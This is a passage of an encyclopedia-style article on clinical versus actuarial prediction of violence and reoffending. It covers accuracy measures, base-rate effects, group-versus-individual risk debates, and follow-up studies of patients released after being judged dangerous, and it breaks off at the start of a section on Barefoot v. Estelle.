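# Clinical and actuarial prediction of dangerousness and reoffending

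## What is being predicted, by whom, and how accuracy is measured

Violence risk assessment means estimating how likely a person is to commit violence or another offence. Courts, parole boards and psychiatric hospitals use these estimates when deciding whom to hold and whom to release. An estimate may come from an expert's impression of the person, from a statistical tool that scores recorded facts such as age and past convictions, or from both. Researchers have compared experts with formulas since the 1920s, and the number of tools has grown. Fazel and Wolf (2018), in *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice*, put it at more than 200 for violence alone. Most studies test predictions against recidivism, meaning a new offence after release. They usually measure it by a new arrest, charge or conviction, so they miss offences that are never recorded.

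### The decisions and the people who make them

Parole is release under supervision before a prison sentence ends. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania decided whether to grant it. Once a prisoner had served half of the maximum term, prison staff wrote a summary recommendation and a case analyst added a report. An interviewer read both, met the prisoner and recommended release or refusal. The interviewer also rated the prisoner's prospects under supervision, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. The parole board made the final decision, but it followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 decisions from the late 1970s.

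That board granted parole in 84.7% of cases, but others release a much smaller share. The Parole Board for England and Wales directed the release of 3,872 prisoners in 2024/25 and kept 12,790 in prison. The California Board of Parole Hearings' *Significant Events as of 5.1.26* (2026) lists 2,438 reviews of nonviolent prisoners with fixed sentences, of which 165 ended in approval. The three boards review different kinds of prisoner, so these figures don't show which is strictest. The board for England and Wales considers only risk. A spokesperson described its task as judging the risk to the public and whether the community could manage it, in a statement issued with the Parole Board's *Redacted decision in the case of John Worboys* (2026), which refused release to a serial sex offender.

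Judges face similar questions at bail hearings, at sentencing, and in civil commitment, which is the compulsory detention of a person outside the criminal process, usually because of mental illness. The behaviour that must be predicted varies by statute. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, points out that American death-penalty statutes that treat dangerousness as a reason for execution require a risk of a violent act. Sexual-predator statutes require a risk of predatory sexual violence, and many civil commitment statutes require a risk of substantial bodily harm. An expert's forecast of reoffending in general, which includes offences such as shoplifting, does not establish any of these specific risks.

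In secure hospitals, the forecast can determine the entire length of a person's detention. Roychowdhury and Adshead (2014), in *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention*, explain that in England a Crown Court judge who has heard from psychiatrists can send a convicted person to hospital and add a restriction order with no time limit. Swedish courts also set no term, and they decide on discharge at regular reviews. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, followed 767 patients who had been fully discharged from the Swedish system and found that their median stay in compulsory care was 54 months.

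### Three ways of reaching a prediction

Mark, an invented prisoner aged 34, is serving four years for breaking a man's jaw outside a pub. He has two earlier convictions for assault, the first at 16. He drank heavily for years, but has stayed sober for 18 months in prison and plans to live with his sister.

Clinical judgment, also called unstructured judgment, is a prediction that an expert makes without a fixed rule. A psychiatrist reads Mark's file and talks to him for two hours. She finds his remorse convincing and his sobriety encouraging, and she writes that his risk is moderate and manageable. No rule determined in advance which facts she would weigh, so a colleague who focused on the assault at 16 might have written something else. The method is quick and can be adapted to each person, which is why it was the usual one for so long.

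An actuarial tool is a fixed rule that turns recorded facts into a score tied to past reoffending rates. The widely used Violence Risk Appraisal Guide-Revised (VRAG-R), for example, estimates men's risk of violent reoffending within 5 to 12 years of release. *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children*, which scored the tool from criminal files, describes 12 items, each with points that reflect how strongly it is associated with later violence. The total, between −34 and 44, places the man in one of nine bins. For Mark, an assessor would look up the facts, add the points and check how often men in his bin were later violent. His 18 months of sobriety would not change his score, because every item is a static factor, one that treatment cannot change.

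In structured professional judgment, the expert rates a set list of risk factors and then decides the risk level without a formula. The best-known list, the HCR-20, has 20 historical, clinical and risk-management factors. As Roychowdhury and Adshead describe the process, the assessor gathers the background, rates each factor as absent, partly present or present, and explains in writing how the factors combine to produce violence. She then works through scenarios of who might get hurt, how badly and how soon. With Mark, she might conclude that he hits strangers when he is drunk and feels mocked, and that the danger lies in the first months after release if he starts drinking again. Finally, she rates his risk as low, medium or high and draws up a plan that includes alcohol treatment.

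Roychowdhury and Adshead prefer this last approach on ethical grounds, while granting that it is not necessarily more reliable or valid than the others. A patient can see the reasoning and dispute it, and treatment can target the changeable factors on the list. Slobogin objects to the final step because "high risk" has no agreed meaning. He would bar experts from using such words in court unless they can attach measured rates to them, or at least some identifiable standard. Actuarial tools can have the same fault. Fazel and Wolf mention a five-item tool in the American state of Georgia that returns low, medium or high with no information about what the categories mean.

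### Kinds of data and ways of combining them

The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book on the subject set off decades of research, distinguished clinical from statistical prediction by how the assessor combines the data, not by whether the data come from interviews or from files and test scores. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes the clinical method as informal contemplation, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, and the mechanical method as a formal procedure such as an equation.

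Both clinical and mechanical prediction can use any kind of data. A psychologist who studies Mark's criminal record and personality-test scores and then makes up her mind is using clinical judgment, even though she has never met him. An interviewer who scores his remorse from 1 to 5 and enters the number into a formula is predicting mechanically. In a 1928 Illinois parole study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess simply counted favourable and unfavourable facts about each prisoner. At the other extreme, Grove and Meehl cite a 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. It combined 30 ratings using preset weights, including a rating of whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character. Structured professional judgment mixes the two methods, since it fixes the list of data but lets the expert decide how to combine them.

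The distinction between clinical and actuarial prediction is not always clear. Dawes and colleagues concede that a person codes virtually every input to a formula, and that an overall impression of someone, entered as a data point, may already combine information clinically.

Still, the distinction determines what a comparison of experts and formulas can prove. If a psychiatrist who has interviewed the prisoners beats a formula that used only their files, she may have won because the interviews held useful information, and a formula that included interview ratings might have matched her. If she loses despite having both the files and the interviews, lack of information can't explain the result. To compare the two methods alone, Dawes and colleagues want both sides to have identical data.

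### From dangerousness to risk

American law in the 1970s treated dangerousness as something a person either had or lacked. *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence* (Steadman, 2000) gives examples of what judges asked psychiatrists in court, such as "Is this person dangerous? Yes or no?" In 1972 the Wisconsin case of *Lessard v. Schmidt* made danger to others the only ground for committing someone to hospital against their will. Legislatures rarely defined dangerousness, and each expert used their own definition. A task force of the American Psychiatric Association concluded in 1974 that dangerousness was neither a psychiatric nor a medical diagnosis, and that psychiatrists had no established expertise in predicting it. The plaintiffs' lawyer in *Lessard* later told Steadman that their side had fought for the standard partly because they knew no existing evidence could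 meet it.

According to Steadman, over the following 25 years researchers broke dangerousness into three parts: the kind and amount of harm, the risk factors an assessor uses to predict it, and the risk level, which is the probability of that harm. This probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, and it can change. It also depends on who makes the assessment, what they know and when they make it, so it is not a trait of the person as height is. In the early 1990s, a group at the University of Pittsburgh began to treat clinicians' forecasts as conditional, with one probability if the patient stays sober and another if he does not.

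A predicted probability of reoffending must also specify the period it covers. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, followed 1,770 people after release and found that 31% had reoffended violently within one year and 43% within two years. Slobogin notes that many instruments give risks over several years, which is of little use to a judge deciding whether to detain someone for the weeks or months before trial. He wants experts who report an actuarial result to say that the defendant resembles a group in which a stated range of percentages commit a specified type of offence within a specified time if they do not receive a specified intervention.

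Some judges reject any statement of that form. In the Minnesota case *In re Linehan*, one justice held that statistics about the violence of other people were irrelevant to the man before the court. Slobogin answers that all general expertise is based on other people. A psychiatrist who testifies about the typical symptoms of schizophrenia is drawing on other patients, and so is a clinician who relies on long experience. He thinks courts should ask whether the group resembles the defendant closely enough.

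It is hard to know how far judges have adopted the newer way of thinking. Steadman found no research on it in 2000, and a court must make a yes-or-no decision about release, whatever the probability.

### Measuring accuracy in a group of 100

Suppose an actuarial tool places each of 100 prisoners in a risk band before their release, and 20 of them reoffend within two years. The base rate, the share of a group who do the thing predicted in the stated period, is 20%.

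| Risk band | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Reoffending rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Medium | 35 | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Low | 40 | 3 | 37 | 7.5% |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |

To turn bands into predictions, someone has to choose a cut-off. If only the high band counts as a prediction of reoffending, the tool has 10 true positives (flagged and reoffended), 15 false positives (flagged but did not reoffend), 10 false negatives (not flagged but reoffended) and 65 true negatives (not flagged and did not reoffend). Four standard measures come from these counts. The last column shows their values when the medium band also counts as a prediction of reoffending.

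| Measure | Meaning | High band flagged | High and medium flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of reoffenders who were flagged | 10/20 = 50% | 17/20 = 85% |
| Specificity | Share of non-reoffenders who were not flagged | 65/80 = 81% | 37/80 = 46% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged people who reoffended | 10/25 = 40% | 17/60 = 28% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged people who did not reoffend | 65/75 = 87% | 37/40 = 93% |

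Sensitivity and specificity are calculated by grouping people according to what they did, then checking what the tool predicted. The two predictive values are the proportions of each prediction that proved correct, which matches the position of a parole board that has a prediction but doesn't yet know the outcome. These measures are often confused. The 15 false positives are 19% of the 80 people who stayed out of trouble and 60% of the 25 people the tool flagged, and writers have called both figures the false positive rate.

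The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of how well a tool predicts reoffending. If the tool predicts that everyone in the high band will reoffend, and nobody else will, it is correct for 75 people in 100. A rule that predicts nobody will reoffend would be correct for 80, but would identify no reoffenders. As the offence becomes rarer, that rule is correct more often, while a real tool's positive predictive value falls.

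Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other, in real data as in the invented group. Sivak and colleagues tested a Swedish tool called FoVOx on their discharged patients. When they flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 5% over two years, sensitivity was 90% and specificity was 35%. At a threshold of 20%, sensitivity was 22% and specificity was 93%. No statistic can determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad each error is. The two errors also affect the people who choose the threshold unequally. Roychowdhury and Adshead observe that a missed case of violence is visible and leads to an inquiry into the staff, while the patient bears the harm of a false positive.

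The AUC ("area under the curve") measures accuracy without requiring a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, with ties counted as half. The invented group has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 909 of them, and the two share a band in 457, so the AUC is (909 + 228.5) / 1,600, or 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Slobogin reports that risk assessment techniques, including clinical ones, generally score above 0.6 and very rarely above 0.75. The AUC measures only how well the scores rank people. An AUC of 0.71 therefore does not mean that 71% of predictions are right, and it gives no information about anyone's actual probability of reoffending.

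Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, has to be checked separately. Suppose the manual for the invented tool gives reoffending rates of 80% for the high band, 40% for the medium and 15% for the low. A board using it would expect 40 reoffenders among the 100 prisoners, twice the real number. The AUC would still be 0.71, because every person would still be in the same band. A board that refused parole to anyone with a predicted chance of reoffending above 50% would refuse it to all 25 high-band prisoners, whose actual reoffending rate is 40%.

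Beaudry and colleagues tested OxRec, a tool built on Swedish prisoners, on people released in England. It reached an AUC of 0.71, but the actual risk was two to three times what it originally predicted. Much of the gap came from how the outcome was defined, since the Swedish data counted only convictions for violence, while the English data also counted people whom the police suspected of it. The researchers reset the tool's baseline risk and rescaled its scores, which kept everyone in the same order and brought the predicted rates close to the observed ones. The adjusted tool still slightly overstated the risk of the lowest-risk prisoners and understated that of the highest-risk.

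## Why predictions of rare violence produce many false alarms

The positive predictive value of a tool falls as violence becomes rarer. A tool that works well among released prisoners would be wrong about nearly everyone it flagged in the general population, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

### From the base rate to the positive predictive value

Call the base rate p. Of everyone assessed, the true positives make up a share of p × sensitivity, and the false positives make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). The positive predictive value (PPV) is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

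PPV = (p × sensitivity) / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

A test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% would have an AUC of 0.80, which is better than almost any technique in use. The table shows its results for 10,000 people at four base rates.

| Base rate | Violent people | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
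| 10% | 1,000 | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 1,980 | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

The test finds four-fifths of the violent people in every row. It also flags a fifth of the harmless people, and at low base rates almost everyone is harmless, so most of the people it flags are harmless.

The same result is easier to calculate with odds. Sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) is 0.8 / 0.2, so a positive result multiplies the odds of violence by four. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the multiplier would have to be 999 for half the positive results to be correct. With the same sensitivity, that requires a specificity of 99.92%.

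Violence as a whole is common among released prisoners. At the two-year rate of 43% in Beaudry and colleagues' English group, about 75% of the people the test flagged would go on to be violent. Killing is far rarer, so the problem of false alarms is worst for the offence that people most want to prevent.

### When a valid test does worse than always predicting "no"

Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, asked when a psychological test improves on the base rate alone. Someone who predicts "no" for everybody is right about a share 1 − p of the group. The test is right about p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × specificity. It therefore does better only if

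p × sensitivity > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity),

which means that it must produce more true positives than false positives. The test in the table passes only where the base rate is above 20%. At 10%, it is right about 80% of people, while the blanket "no" is right about 90%. The test is still valid in the sense that the people it flags are more often violent than the rest.

Whether a real tool does better than predicting that no one will be violent can depend on the cut-off. Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reproduce the results for 618 offenders scored on the original Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which preceded the VRAG-R.

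| VRAG category | People | Later violent | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 71 | 6 | 8% |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 12% |
| 4 | 111 | 19 | 17% |
| 5 | 116 | 41 | 35% |
| 6 | 96 | 42 | 44% |
| 7 | 74 | 41 | 55% |
| 8 | 29 | 22 | 76% |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Predicting that none of them would be violent would have been right 69% of the time. Flagging people in categories 7 to 9 raises accuracy to 74%. But if the assessor also flags categories 5 and 6, where most people were not violent, accuracy falls to 67%, which is lower than without the tool.

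Meehl later applied this reasoning to the detention of mentally ill people. Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, imagined that one person in 1,000 will kill and that a test is 95% accurate for both killers and non-killers. If 100,000 people took it, the test would identify 95 of the 100 future killers, along with 4,995 people who would never kill. That is about 53 non-killers for each killer (the article gives 54), and a PPV of 1.9%.

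No such test existed, so Livermore and colleagues also considered detaining people based on a diagnosis. They assumed, but did not show, that people with paranoia kill at five times the normal rate. At that rate, committing all of them would mean holding 199 people who would not kill for every one who would. Giving the hypothetical test to this group and committing only those who tested positive would reduce the 199 to about ten.

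That last calculation also limits what the example proves. Courts usually assess people who have already come to notice, often through violence, and such a group has a higher base rate than the whole population. The selection helps only if it picks out more dangerous people, and in 1968 the three authors knew of no actuarial data showing that selecting for paranoia did so.

### One label, many rates

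If the PPV depends on the base rate, people whom the same tool labels high risk should be violent at different rates in different places. Singh, Fazel and colleagues tested this in a 2014 review of 57 samples, covering 13,045 people in 13 countries. They calculated how many people in the high-risk group had gone on to be violent. Mossman (2015) cites the review in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities* as evidence that the rates attached to scores vary from place to place.

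The average was 55% over a follow-up of about four and a half years, but individual samples ranged from 0% to 100%. Converted to yearly rates, the samples had a median of 12.9%, and half fell between 6.5% and 19%. The researchers attributed 92% of the variation to differences between the studies rather than to chance.

The same was true within single tools. Across ten samples, the share of people in the VRAG's high-risk group who were violent per year ranged from 6.5% to 75%. For the Static-99, a ten-item tool for sex offenders, the range across nine samples was 3.4% to 13.6%. Some of the extreme values are probably artefacts, because the researchers divided each rate by the length of follow-up and one study lasted less than a month. But the general pattern fits the formula. The odds of violence in the high-risk group rose by 7% for each percentage-point increase in the rate of violence among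 people outside it.

A clinician therefore can't assume that a probability from a tool's manual holds locally. The remedy is to use the local base rate, but Singh and colleagues knew of no resource that gave clinicians these rates for different kinds of violence and patients.

### How high the risk must be to justify detention

Counting correct predictions treats a false positive and a miss as equally bad. If they are not, their relative cost determines the best cut-off.

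Let F be the cost of detaining someone who would have been harmless, and M the cost of releasing someone who turns out to be violent. For a person whose probability of violence is p, detention has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and release has an expected cost of p × M. Detention is the less costly choice when

p > F / (F + M).

If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Livermore and colleagues instead used the maxim, usually credited to the English jurist William Blackstone, that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer. Making F ten times M gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%. In the VRAG data, only the top category, which contains nine people, exceeds this threshold, so a court that took the maxim literally could use this tool to detain almost nobody. Even the top category may fall short, since Imrey and Dawid fitted a curve to the trend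 across all nine categories and obtained a range of 76% to 89% for the top one.

The formula also works in reverse. Anyone who detains people above a given risk is implicitly setting a price on each error.

| Lowest risk that leads to detention | Implied cost of the errors |
|---|---|
| 91% | A needless detention is 10 times as bad as a miss |
| 50% | The two are equally bad |
| 20% | A miss is 4 times as bad as a needless detention |
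| 5% | A miss is 19 times as bad |
| 0.5% | A miss is 199 times as bad |

The bottom row corresponds to committing everyone with paranoia in the 1968 example. For present-day patients, the 2014 review's median of 12.9% is a rough guide. A hospital that holds people for a year because 12.9% of them would otherwise be violent is treating a violent act as at least about seven times as bad as a needless year of detention. The true ratio is probably higher, since 12.9% is the group's average and some of those held will be below it. Detention on these terms roughly reverses Blackstone's ratio. Direct evidence on how many detainees would have been harmless comes from people whom the authorities judged dangerous but did not confine or execute as planned, including the Baxstrom patients in New York and defendants in Texas capital cases.

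A sevenfold ratio may be defensible. Many people would accept a stranger's unnecessary month in hospital to prevent a killing, though perhaps not to prevent a punch, and F grows with every additional year of detention. Livermore and colleagues were troubled that society applies the ratio so selectively. They noted that sociological data could already be used to identify groups in which 50% to 80% of people would commit crimes within a short time, yet nobody proposed locking them up in advance. One defence of this difference is that mentally ill people can be treated, but Livermore and colleagues saw no reason to think other dangerous people were less treatable.

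### Can a group's rate apply to one person?

This reasoning assumes that the rate in a group is relevant to each member, which the psychologist Gordon Allport denied in 1942. He argued that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. In Allport's view, each delinquent is either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and someone who knew all the causes at work in the delinquent's life could say which.

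Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) raised a statistical version of the objection in *Authors' reply*. Researchers build actuarial tools from data on groups, but courts use them to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, so they questioned how precise the estimates are for one person. They were defending a paper in which they had calculated two margins of error for each VRAG category. In category 5, where 35% were later violent, the 95% confidence interval for the group's rate ran from 27% to 44%. For an individual in that category, they put the interval at 3% to 91%. They concluded that margins this wide made the results for individuals "virtually meaningless".

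They obtained the wider interval by setting the number of people to one in the standard formula for a group's rate. In their own illustration, a player draws one card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond. The player can't be sure of winning, but the chance is known to be exactly 75%. Their method puts it between 12% and 99%. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, points out that the success rate on a single draw can only be 0% or 100%, and no confidence interval usefully describes that.

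Hanson and Howard argued in 2010 that decision-makers cannot judge the accuracy of a risk assessment from individual intervals. A person either reoffends or doesn't, so if the chance of reoffending is between 5% and 95%, a range meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time has to include both possibilities. This is true even when the probability is known exactly, so a wide range is not evidence of a bad tool.

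Imrey and Dawid show why setting the sample size to one fails mathematically. When 13% of a group reoffend, the calculation requires a sample in which 0.13 of a person reoffends and 0.87 does not. The formula is also an approximation that breaks down in tiny samples. With one person and a true risk of 20%, the supposed 95% interval contains the true risk only 80% of the time. Above all, even with a sample size of one, the formula still estimates the group's rate, only less well.

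They call the rate among people with the same score an "individualized" risk, and reserve "individual" risk for whatever chance is unique to the person. They then describe two populations in which 60% reoffend: one in which everyone has a 60% chance, and another in which 60% of people are certain to reoffend and the rest never will. If two people are drawn at random from either population, the probability is 36% that both reoffend, 48% that exactly one does, and 16% that neither does. Researchers who see only one outcome per person can't determine which population they are studying, however many people they follow.

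Allport may therefore be right that each delinquent's future is already settled, but follow-up data could neither confirm nor refute this. Even if he is right, the best forecast for someone about whom nothing else is known would still be 60%. Researchers can estimate an individual's risk of migraines by observing the same patient over many weeks. Estimating someone's risk of serious violence this way would mean leaving them free to commit it repeatedly.

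Mossman uses the VRAG figures to show that a forecast can guide a decision without predicting the outcome. In his story, two sisters bet on pennies drawn from nine jars, and the share of Denver-minted pennies in each jar matches the share of violent offenders in each VRAG category. Of 111 pennies drawn from the fourth jar, 19 were from Denver, so a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from Denver is worth about 17 cents. Paying 50 cents for it would be foolish, even though neither sister knows which mint the next penny will come from.

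### What remains of the objection

These replies refute the claim that a group rate is useless for deciding about one person. They also show that clinical judgment has no advantage here, since a psychiatrist cannot know a person's unique risk either. Imrey and Dawid point out that if risk assessment required narrow margins of error around individual risk, every method would have to be abandoned.

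Choosing which group to use is a harder problem. Suppose that 35% of men with Mark's score are later violent, but only 20% of men with the same score who have been sober for over a year are. Both figures can be accurate because they describe different groups. Adding his age, his plan to live with his sister and his conduct in prison would narrow the group and produce further figures, until the group contained only Mark and no rate could be calculated. Dawid finds no unambiguous solution to this "problem of the reference class". In his view, there is no objective individual risk, only a risk relative to the information used.

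Some forecasts are still better than others. Dawid would judge an assessor by calibration, meaning that forecasts should match outcomes both overall and within any subgroup that the assessor's information can pick out. In a place where it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average but has missed the pattern. An assessor who knows only VRAG categories should give the true reoffending rate for each one. An assessor who knows more should use it, but detailed forecasts are harder to get right because fewer past cases resemble the new one. Dawid suggests that a statute could settle which facts count. A prisoner could still appeal because the assessment left out something relevant, but would have to make a good case for it.

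Imrey and Dawid leave several other criticisms unanswered. Some tools rest on small samples, two tools may disagree about the same person, and rates can go out of date or fail to transfer to another community. Better data could reduce most of these faults, but it would not resolve a person's objection to being locked up because of what other people with the same score have done. Mossman, who defends the mathematics, also finds it offensive to confine people on the principles of rational betting, but he regards that as a moral or legal position about the proper grounds for detention.

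## People held as dangerous and then released

A parole board that keeps a man in prison because it expects him to attack someone will never find out whether it was right, because nobody can observe what he would have done if released. The board does learn what happens to the people it releases, but it judged those people safe, so it can use their records to find its misses but not its false positives, the people it wrongly judged dangerous.

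Hospitals have the same problem. *Clinical Prediction of Violent Behavior* (Monahan, 1981) points out that the rate of violence among people referred for commitment will stay unknown unless someone is willing to leave some of them free. A fair test therefore needs people whom experts judged dangerous but who went free for reasons unrelated to their risk. No hospital would volunteer for such an experiment, but from 1966 American courts created several by ruling that states had detained people unlawfully.

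### The Baxstrom patients

Police in Rochester, New York, arrested Johnnie Baxstrom for assault in 1958, and a court sent him to prison for up to three years. In 1961 officials moved him to Dannemora, a prison-service hospital for mentally ill convicts. His sentence expired that December, but Dannemora kept him because state psychiatrists considered him too dangerous for an ordinary mental hospital. In February 1966 the Supreme Court ruled in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had denied him equal protection of the law, because other people facing commitment could have a jury decide whether they were dangerous and he could not. A jury then found that he did not need to be in any hospital. He left in May and died during epileptic seizures in June.

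The ruling also covered other patients at Dannemora and at Matteawan, the state's second secure hospital. New York moved 967 of them to 18 civil hospitals, where the staff dreaded their arrival. Steadman (1973) reports what happened over about the next four years in *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*. His team drew a random sample of 199 of the 920 men, added all 47 women, and searched the hospital and criminal records of all 246.

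Records showed that 20% of the sampled patients assaulted someone, in hospital or outside. Of the full 967, only 26 ever returned to a secure hospital. In the sample, 121 patients left the civil hospitals for the community, where they spent an average of 28.5 months. Police arrested 21 of them, or 17%. Nine were convicted, and only three of the 17 counts were felonies: grand larceny, possession of a dangerous weapon and robbery. Steadman later wrote that for every patient who proved assaultive, four had been wrongly thought dangerous.

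To judge whether these rates were high, the researchers also followed 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the preceding two years.

| | Baxstrom patients | Patients approved for transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Average age at transfer, men | 48 | 58 |
| Average age at transfer, women | 51 | 64 |
| Any recorded assault | 20% | 6% |
| Released to the community | 49% | 36% |
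| Rearrested, of those released | 17% | 12% |

The Baxstrom patients' assault rate was more than three times that of the approved patients, although Steadman thought the Baxstrom patients compared well. The psychiatrists' choices were therefore not random. The approved patients were about ten years older and had less serious criminal histories, which may explain much of the gap. The psychiatrists may have ranked patients in roughly the right order while greatly overestimating how many were dangerous.

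The researchers had hoped to find out which patients became violent. Of the many background facts they tested, only age and criminal history distinguished the 26 patients who returned to secure hospitals. Those patients were 33 on average when they were transferred, compared with 47 for the whole group. The men who returned averaged 9.2 on a criminal history scale from 0 to 15, compared with 6.0 for all the men. Yet more than 90% of the patients who scored 9 or higher never returned to a secure hospital.

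Combining age and score worked better, but still produced more errors than assuming that no one would be violent. The researchers later examined 98 released patients, 36 of whom were under 50 and had a score of at least 5. Eleven of the 36 were violent, as were three of the other 62. Detaining all 36 would have prevented most of the violence, but would also have meant holding 25 people who were not violent. Including the three violent patients it would have missed, this rule would have made 28 errors, compared with 14 for assuming that no one would be violent.

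Arrest records also missed some of the violence. Seven of the 14 violent patients were returned to hospital for what they did without being arrested. The true number of assaults was probably higher than even the fuller count, which included only incidents that someone had written down.

Age is a bigger obstacle to generalising from Baxstrom. These patients had spent an average of 14 years in secure hospitals. Some may have been dangerous when first detained and become less so as they aged, in which case the psychiatrists' original prediction was sound but should have been revised. Half were still in civil hospitals, supervised by staff, when the study ended, and those who left often did so because someone outside was willing to sponsor them. Steadman did not think the results justified closing secure hospitals. He expected the defendants then entering those hospitals, whose average age was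 about 30, to be a better guide to current practice.

### Younger defendants and sex offenders

A federal court ordered a similar release in Pennsylvania. In *Dixon v. Attorney General* (1971), it held that the state had unconstitutionally committed patients to a maximum-security hospital, and 586 people left without having been declared cured. Thornberry and Jacoby traced them through hospital and police records and interviewed some of them. In *The Criminally Insane*, they dispute the belief that inmates of such hospitals are extraordinarily violent and question the need for these institutions, which then held some 15,000 Americans.

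In both cases, the prediction of danger was mostly implied by the decision to keep someone in a secure hospital. In 1971, a New York law made the prediction explicit by requiring two psychiatrists to tell the court whether a defendant who was unfit to stand trial was dangerous, though it defined a dangerous person as one whose presence in an ordinary hospital would endanger others. Defendants found dangerous and those found not dangerous both went first to secure hospitals, and many later reached the community. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* describes how he and Joseph Cocozza compared the two groups over three years.

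Defendants whom the psychiatrists had called dangerous were arrested for a violent crime after release about as often as those they had called not dangerous (14%, or 13 of 96, compared with 16%, or 11 of 70). During their first stay in hospital, 42% of the "dangerous" group and 36% of the others assaulted someone, a difference that could be due to chance. This is stronger evidence against psychiatrists' predictions than Baxstrom, because the defendants were younger and the comparison group had received the opposite prediction. But the groups were small, and the results are compatible with a true rate of violent arrest up to about nine percentage points higher in the "dangerous" group.

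The main contrary evidence came from a treatment centre in Bridgewater, Massachusetts, where most of the patients were convicted sex offenders. The psychiatrist Harry Kozol and his colleagues recommended 386 patients for release, and 8% of them later committed violent offences. Courts released another 49 patients against the team's advice, and 34.7% of them later committed violent offences. Kozol's team concluded that clinicians could reliably diagnose dangerousness.

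Steadman rejected that conclusion because the two groups had not spent the same time at liberty. The patients recommended for release included 82 who had first been treated for an average of 43 months, which left them only 5 to 11 months in the community before the follow-up ended. Among the 49, the 18 who had also received treatment were free for 18 to 24 months. The remaining patients' time at risk could not be determined. Where the times are known, patients among the 49 had about two and a half times as long to reoffend, which could account for much, though perhaps not all, of the fourfold difference. Even if the team could pick out riskier patients, about two-thirds of those it wanted to keep committed no known violent offence.

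Legislatures passed new laws for detaining sex offenders in the 1990s. Twenty American states and the federal government can now hold a "sexually violent predator" indefinitely after his prison sentence ends, if a mental abnormality makes him likely to commit further predatory sex crimes. In 2016 they were holding 5,355 people under these laws. When the Supreme Court upheld the Kansas law in 1997, it accepted without asking for data the legislature's statement that such men were very likely to reoffend.

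*Assessing the Real Risk of Sexually Violent Predators* (Lave and Zimring, 2018) describes a study by Jesus Padilla, a researcher at California's Atascadero State Hospital. Padilla followed men who had the same risk factors as men committed as sexually violent predators but had left the hospital untreated. Within 4.8 years, police had arrested six of the 93 (6.5%) for a new sex crime. Lave and Zimring used internal memos and emails to show that the state's mental health department suppressed the study, and they got the data files only after a long public-records dispute.

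A better-known study from Washington State found more reoffending, a difference Lave and Zimring attribute largely to the men's ages. Arrests also miss sex crimes that nobody reports, so 6.5% is a minimum. And if the system tended to release the safer men, those it kept might reoffend more often if they were released. But 6.5% is still far below what "likely" suggests, and a state that detains people on a claim that they will reoffend should have stronger evidence against that figure than these objections.

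### "One out of three"

The psychologist John Monahan summarised the first wave of this research in his 1981 book. As Steadman quotes him, psychiatrists and psychologists were accurate in "no more than one out of three predictions of violent behavior". Monahan limited this claim to predictions over several years about people in institutions who had been violent before and had a diagnosis of mental illness, so it does not cover a psychiatrist's forecast for the next few days on a ward or predictions about ordinary prisoners.

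Monahan's figure is a positive predictive value, so judging the experts' skill also requires knowing how often the people they considered safe were violent. If Kozol's numbers were reliable, an expert who was right about one patient in three would still have identified a group with four times the usual risk. The New York psychiatrists were right about one defendant in seven, and the defendants they considered safe were just as violent. The phrase "wrong two times out of three" reached the Supreme Court, although Kozol's result would suggest some skill and the New York result does not.

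### Barefoot v. Estelle

Since 1973, Texas juries have had to decide before imposing a death sentence whether the defendant would probably commit violent crimes that made him "a continuing threat to society". At Thomas Barefoot's sentencing for murder, this was in practice the only issue. He had four earlier convictions, two for drugs and two for possessing firearms, all nonviolent. According to Blackmun in *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the prosecution spent more than half of the hearing on testimony from two psychiatrists, John Holbrook and James Grigson, who had never examined Barefoot or asked to.

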